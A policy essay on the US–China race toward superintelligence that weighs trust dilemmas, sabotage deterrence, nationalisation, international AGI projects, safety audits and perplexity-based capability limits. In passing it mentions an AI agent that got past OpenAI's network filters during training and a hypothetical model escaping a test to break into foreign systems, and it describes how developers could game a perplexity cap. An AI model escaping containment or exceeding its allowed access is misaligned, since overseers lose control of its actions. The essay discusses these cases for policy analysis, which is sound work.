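The only difference is what a country gets by racing alone. If that is worth 12, the United States should race whatever it expects China to do. If it is worth 2, the United States should race only if it thinks China probably will. In the second case, let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, about 11%.

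This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. Inspections would only have to make each country moderately confident that the other was holding back. But the threshold is low because of the numbers they chose. If racing alone were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50% confident.

So the argument depends heavily on how dangerous it would be to win. People who think the United States could build superintelligence first, control it, and avoid both a war and a coup will see a prisoner's dilemma, while people who think the race would probably end badly even for the winner will see a trust dilemma. Inspections can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the technology.

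Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still race to build it. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which would be just as bad. Going ahead is then less risky. Holding back becomes safer if inspections bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, or if racing is likely enough to cause a war. With a separate 15% chance of a war equally bad for the country, going ahead carries a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, compared with 20% for holding back.

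The argument about war has weak points too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would attack a nuclear power over a technology that many of them still regard as science fiction, though they think the risk would rise if one country's AI were visibly improving very fast. They also cite James Fearon, a political scientist who expects countermeasures to keep nuclear deterrents working even against superintelligence. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to hurry. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s to stop it building a bomb, even though no other country could have retaliated with one.

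Inspection may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and that no economy would yet depend on it. But the leading AI companies now train their most advanced models partly to sell them. A satellite can find a huge data centre, but it can't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or training something more dangerous. Inspectors on site might learn commercial and military secrets, which is a common reason for countries to refuse arms control. Katzke and Futerman accept that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

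The argument also applies only to a sudden, decisive advance. If AI improves gradually and other countries can keep up, the first to build a better system won't dominate the rest. A government could then support its AI industry for ordinary economic reasons without falling into the trap, but it would not need a crash programme.

### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that if one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The rivals could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with the model's training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. They propose using this threat to keep the peace, since no country would make an attempt it knew its rivals would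 sabotage. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they think rivals would act to stop it.

Under nuclear deterrence, a country can wait until somebody has launched an attack before it retaliates, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, when nobody outside is sure how close it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American domination would do China 100 units of harm and a war would do it 200. An attack on the project has a 50% chance of stopping it and a 10% chance of starting a war. The attack then causes China an expected 20 units of harm, and prevents 50 multiplied by the chance that the project would otherwise have succeeded. It is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. If the attack had only a 25% chance of working, China would do better to wait until it was more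 than 80% sure that the project would succeed.

The threat would therefore do little to stop a project in its early stages, and would be strongest just before the project finished, when both countries would be most nervous. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre. Rendall and colleagues also think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project. If they couldn't, a country would have to choose between bombing a nuclear power's territory and accepting defeat.

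Katzke and Futerman point out that gathering a national project in one place for security makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. Several companies with data centres across the country would be harder to knock out, though spies would have more ways in. Merging them might therefore protect secrets better but make an attack more tempting. Forethought raises the possibility that China would respond to a merger by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

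Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a race without such deterrence would be worse. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. But a government willing to take that risk might respond to the threat of sabotage by burying its data centres and continuing.

### Is AI enough like the bomb?

The case for nationalising AI companies relies partly on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine a private company improvising the atomic bomb, or a technology billionaire with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, laws and military traditions have restrained governments for centuries, while the special arrangements AI companies set up to govern themselves collapsed when first tested.

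In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) agrees that the comparison is a useful warning about putting so much responsibility in one person's hands. But an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. She notes that most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with this power, and that members of Congress have tried to limit it. If the government ran AI the same way, nationalisation would move decisions from several chief executives to one president. Whether that is an improvement depends on the checks on the president, as it would with any single project.

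She also writes that a nuclear weapon kills people when somebody launches it, while a released AI model can do harm much later, through the many people who use it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A secret national project could delay the release of an AI model, but the government would still have to decide who could use its models, and models are far easier to copy than bombs.

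One reader of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defended comparing AI to the atomic bomb. The reader argued that a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is difficult to produce and fairly easy to monitor, and that an enormous cluster of computers could play the same role for AI. This similarity is real and is why most proposals for controlling AI focus on chips. But the same chips also run ordinary products for millions of customers, and a trained model can run on far fewer computers than the cluster that made it. Someone who steals a model therefore doesn't need the cluster, whereas the owner of a reactor has to keep buying uranium.

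Nationalisation may also be less inevitable than Aschenbrenner thought. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of leading developers, but Forethought argues that they needn't reduce it to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two companies could split the income and both profit. The government could meet its military needs through contracts, as it does with aircraft makers. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but he was describing a race run largely by private companies.

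*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of his 2024 essays, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on how governments would behave. He had not expected governments to respond with commercial deals and looser export controls. His forecast of a government project could still come true, since its deadline has not passed, but by December 2026 nobody had merged the leading companies.

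### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of *The Manhattan Trap*, recommended that the United States and China start with a dialogue between officials and technical experts, then work out how to check that neither was building superintelligence. They have now taken the first step. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

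A channel for reporting incidents could prevent some dangerous misunderstandings. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into Chinese systems, for example, Washington could quickly explain that it was an accident. But neither country would learn from the channel how far the other had got with its most advanced models, and each would need to know that before it could safely hold back.

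Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

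Even a written version of that promise would cover how armies use AI, not how fast companies or governments develop it. The two leaders announced no limit on training, no inspections and no procedure for a joint pause. Their talks weaken Aschenbrenner's claim that China would negotiate only after it had clearly lost, since the two countries are talking while their companies are still competing. But talking requires little of either government, and neither has yet made a concession that would slow its own AI development.

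Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to limit development fail. Whichever country built superintelligence first would then know more about how to control it. Joint research requires less trust than a pause, because neither country has to believe that the other has stopped. Each would still have to decide which findings it could share without helping its rival build more powerful systems.

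## What lies between one project and an open industry?

In 1946 the United States offered to hand the most dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international body and leave the rest to individual countries and companies. The idea came from five State Department consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them. Their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson was the official who oversaw the work.

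### A monopoly on the dangerous step only

The consultants first considered letting each country run its own nuclear industry under inspection. They rejected this because a reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. Inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with a lawful plant, and the government could change its mind after they left. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want a career policing other people's work.

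The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every enrichment plant and every reactor able to make plutonium in quantity. Countries and companies could get licences for safer work, such as small research reactors and medical isotopes. This would have made inspection much simpler, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also do its own research, so that its staff could recognise new dangers. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have plants on theirs.

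The plan would have ended the race between countries to make bomb material if everyone kept to it. It would not have prevented accidents at the authority's own plants, and it relied on a boundary between safe and dangerous work that could move. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in isotopes that would make it hard to use in a bomb. This works fairly well for uranium, but in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from what it later called reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a lot of the isotope that was supposed to denature it.

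President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch loosened the authority's ownership of the mines and added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had said little about punishment. They expected a violation to serve as a warning to other countries, which would then decide for themselves how to respond.

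The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto, but the order of the steps was at least as big a problem. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union would first have to open its territory to foreign inspectors and give up its own programme, in return for a promise that the Americans would disarm later. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The Americans would then have had to disarm on the promise of future controls. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946. Five days later the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

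Historians generally doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan, and Congress might not have either. Baruch's changes probably made an unlikely agreement slightly less likely. Lilienthal's consultants had a good way to tell a safe programme from a dangerous one, but nobody found a way to move from one country's monopoly to one shared by all countries without some country having to go first.

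### One trainer of base models

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's note on merging the West's AGI projects, has suggested a similar division for AI. One project would do all the pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It would also check the resulting base model for catastrophic risks and do any further training those two jobs required. More than five private companies would then adapt the base model, build products from it and compete to sell them.

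The project could not sell anything itself, so it couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or steer the technology towards its own profit. Western companies would not race each other in pretraining. Davidson thinks this might combine the main advantages of one project and several, but says that somebody needs to work out whether the project's power could be limited in this way. He also accepts that the project could still be racing against foreign ones.

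The project would have considerable power even without customers. Davidson would let it train AI agents to do AI research, which would give its staff access to some of the most useful AI in the world. A secret loyalty or a mistake in the base model could also pass into every company's products. The companies could look for such faults, but none would have an independently trained model to compare it with.

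A more basic difficulty is that most of the danger may no longer arise in pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. They scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Under Davidson's division, the companies could still race each other at that stage. The agent that got through OpenAI's network filters in September 2026 was also in training at the time, rather than a base model.

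The project could keep the model weights on its own computers and approve each company's further training. That would close the gap but also give the project a say in every product, which the division was meant to avoid. Lilienthal's consultants could license a small research reactor because it couldn't easily produce a bomb. A base model is much more like enriched uranium, since it contains most of what a company needs to build something dangerous.

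### A project owned by several countries

Another way to limit a single project's power is to divide its ownership. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a jointly owned project modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. He tentatively prefers it to an American government project, regulated private companies, or a project led by the United Nations.

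He wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI so that it could slow down at critical moments. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. He also wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. He thinks a UN project would be more legitimate, but less feasible and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. They would leave Taiwan out at first to make it easier for China to join later. Members would stop training models with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved. Other countries that accepted the same limit would get cheap access to some of the project's AI and a share of its profits. Countries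 that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies could otherwise manage. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for giving the developers more control over when to stop and start.

Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that accepted the rules 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. All nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds required.

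This check on the United States may be weaker than it looks, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. It could then win a two-thirds vote alone, and only the founders' separate agreement would restrain it. MacAskill's draft treaty, printed with the proposal, requires the two-thirds vote but doesn't mention that agreement.

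Votes also matter little if one member can seize the machines. Half the data centres would be in the United States, so MacAskill suggests giving every founder a switch that could shut them all down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds agreed. He concedes that the United States might refuse the switches. In that case each founder might own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those, much as Lilienthal's consultants wanted to spread the nuclear plants among countries.

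MacAskill's main reservations are that the arrangement would be so unusual, might be slow and badly run, and would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. In a footnote to the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that automating AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what people want. Either would weaken the case for such a drastic arrangement.

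The proposal also leaves the rivalry with China largely in place. China could join, but eight American allies would have helped write the rules, and the United States would have more than half the votes. The Soviet Union faced a similar prospect in 1946, when it could expect to lose most votes in any international authority. If the Chinese government thought its own companies were close behind, it might prefer to lose the trade and keep racing.

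### A careful public competitor

A government can also leave private companies alone and start its own slower, safer project. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed could improve the outcome even without a monopoly. If the public project develops AGI first, the AGI is safer, and the project's presence can make private companies more careful.

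The effect on private companies is less obvious. In the earlier example, AGI had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that cost every firm 100, and otherwise brought the winner 60. Suppose a public developer's AGI would have only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a firm might also reduce its own risk to 5%.

| Value to a private firm | If its own AGI has a 40% risk | If its own AGI has a 5% risk |
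|---|---|---|
| It wins | −4 | 52 |
| A careless rival wins | −40 | −40 |
| The public developer wins | −5 | −5 |

Even if its own AGI is dangerous, the firm gains 36 by beating a careless rival, but it gains only 1 by beating the public developer. It has little reason to beat the public developer unless it can do so safely. But a firm that believes its own AGI is safe still gains 57 by winning, and the most overconfident companies most need slowing down.

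The public developer also needs a real chance of winning. If it is years behind, private firms can ignore it and worry only about each other. Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach, but the best-known Swiss public model, Apertus, was well behind the leading commercial models when two federal universities and the national computing centre released it in 2025. Apertus is useful to researchers who want an open model, but no American company would slow down for fear that it would reach AGI first.

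Getting a project to the front would cost a government tens of billions of dollars a year, and it would have to keep paying while private companies released better products. Politicians might then tell the project to hurry. If it did, it would become another competitor in the race, with its own chance of an accident. This arrangement is easier to try than a merger because nobody has to give up a company, but it works only if other developers believe that the project will stay careful when it falls behind.

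### Auditing safety without limiting speed

Governments can also let companies keep competing but give them all the same rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

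The accord calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work. An outside auditor should check them again, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

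These checks could catch a fault that a company had missed or ignored, but they do less to address competition. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so each company still gains as much by speeding up. If the audits led three racing labs to raise the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of a catastrophe in Gan's baseline would fall from 75% to 54%. A common rule on research, with the same share used for safety, would lower it to 4%.

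The audits achieve so little in the model partly because labs race harder when they are safer. They raise the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves none for customers. Real companies need customers, so they would probably speed up less. Gan also considers audits that make safety research more productive without changing the resources labs devote to it. Labs again respond by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

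INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, told every company the others' grades and was backed by a government regulator. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so a company may never learn that a rival failed one. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

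The signatories of the voluntary safety pact agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows that Congress might later turn the commitments into law. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A law would force careless companies to accept audits, but they could still race unless it also limited development.

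### A shared limit on capability

Two months later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of this kind on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

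Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) thought that limits which keep moving amount to no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit that moves only when safety improves could still hold developers back for years. But Downes may be right if the companies decide for themselves when safety has improved enough.

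They did suggest a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The test uses text the model has never seen and records the probability *p* that the model gives to each word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and

perplexity = exp(loss)

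A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely options. Lower values of both are better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's losses on its own unpublished computer code. The other columns follow from those losses, assuming natural logarithms.

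| Stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Models began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next range to watch | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki thinks models in the last row might bring breakthroughs in how to train AI, perhaps as early as 2027. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific target.

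Perplexity has an advantage over the limit on calculations in MacAskill's treaty because it measures the result of pretraining, regardless of how the developer achieved it. Developers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of calculations, so a limit of 10²⁷ allows more capable models every year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point from a member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

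Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's openness on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's figures in return. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index. If an agreement capped only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

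In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because the companies would move staff and computers to work that the cap didn't restrict.

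The measure is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". Suppose that fragments with that letter make up 1% of the test, and the model gives each a one in a billion chance. Each adds −ln(10⁻⁹), or about 20.7, to the total, which raises the average loss by about 0.2. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.90, the same as GPT-4o. An inspector could easily spot this trick, but a company could choose a subtler one.

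Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and would accept it as part of a wider agreement. Pachocki had already acknowledged several of the problems, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Computer code contains arbitrary choices, such as the names programmers give to variables, that no model could predict. The closer a model gets to the minimum possible loss, the more significant a small fall in loss might be.

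Unlike an equal delay, a fixed limit could also let followers catch up while the leading companies waited at it. More companies would then start level when the limit loosened, and close contests are the most dangerous in several of the race models. The agreement would therefore need to control how fast companies moved between limits as well as where they stopped.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

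In the United States, such an agreement might violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who jointly delay a better product keep it from their customers. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation as a way to share technology for the public good, but the government argued that it had slowed the technology's development. The companies settled without admitting the charge and promised not to make such an agreement in the future.

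AI companies that agreed to pause because racing was dangerous might not be able to defend the agreement against an antitrust challenge on safety grounds. A national society of engineers made a similar argument for banning its members from competing on price, which it feared would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

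Shared safety standards carry less antitrust risk. According to Gan, official guidance lets courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, which they would not do for price-fixing. But Gan also cites lawyers who think the regular meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It could also exempt agreements about safety, but companies might then use the exemption to protect their profits or keep out newcomers.

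### Who would check?

A legal agreement would still need verification, because a company that secretly carried on while the others waited would gain a lead. As with a promise to stop, it matters how quickly the others would notice.

OpenAI's two essays don't name an outside inspector. Each company would measure its models on its own code, and Kaplan points out that scores from different companies can't be compared. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text and test every model on it. It would have to measure loss per character, because companies divide text into fragments of different lengths and longer fragments are harder to predict. Kaplan proposes both evaluators who work inside the companies and independent testers, and thinks that scrutiny from regulators might discourage cheating.

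But a test covers only the models that a company hands over. To find a hidden one, inspectors would have to account for the company's chips and check what each large group of them was doing. Lilienthal's consultants wanted to avoid this kind of inspection, in which lawful and forbidden work happen in the same building. MacAskill's treaty makes inspection easier, because a large training run without permission breaks the rules whatever its purpose. Under a perplexity limit, every company could keep running huge data centres, and inspectors would have to judge what those centres produced.

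Chinese developers would also have to be included, or American companies would wait while their foreign rivals caught up. Among models already released, the Chinese ones might be easier to check than the American ones. Anyone can measure the perplexity of a base model that its developer has published for download, as Ivanov did, but the best American models stay on their companies' own computers.
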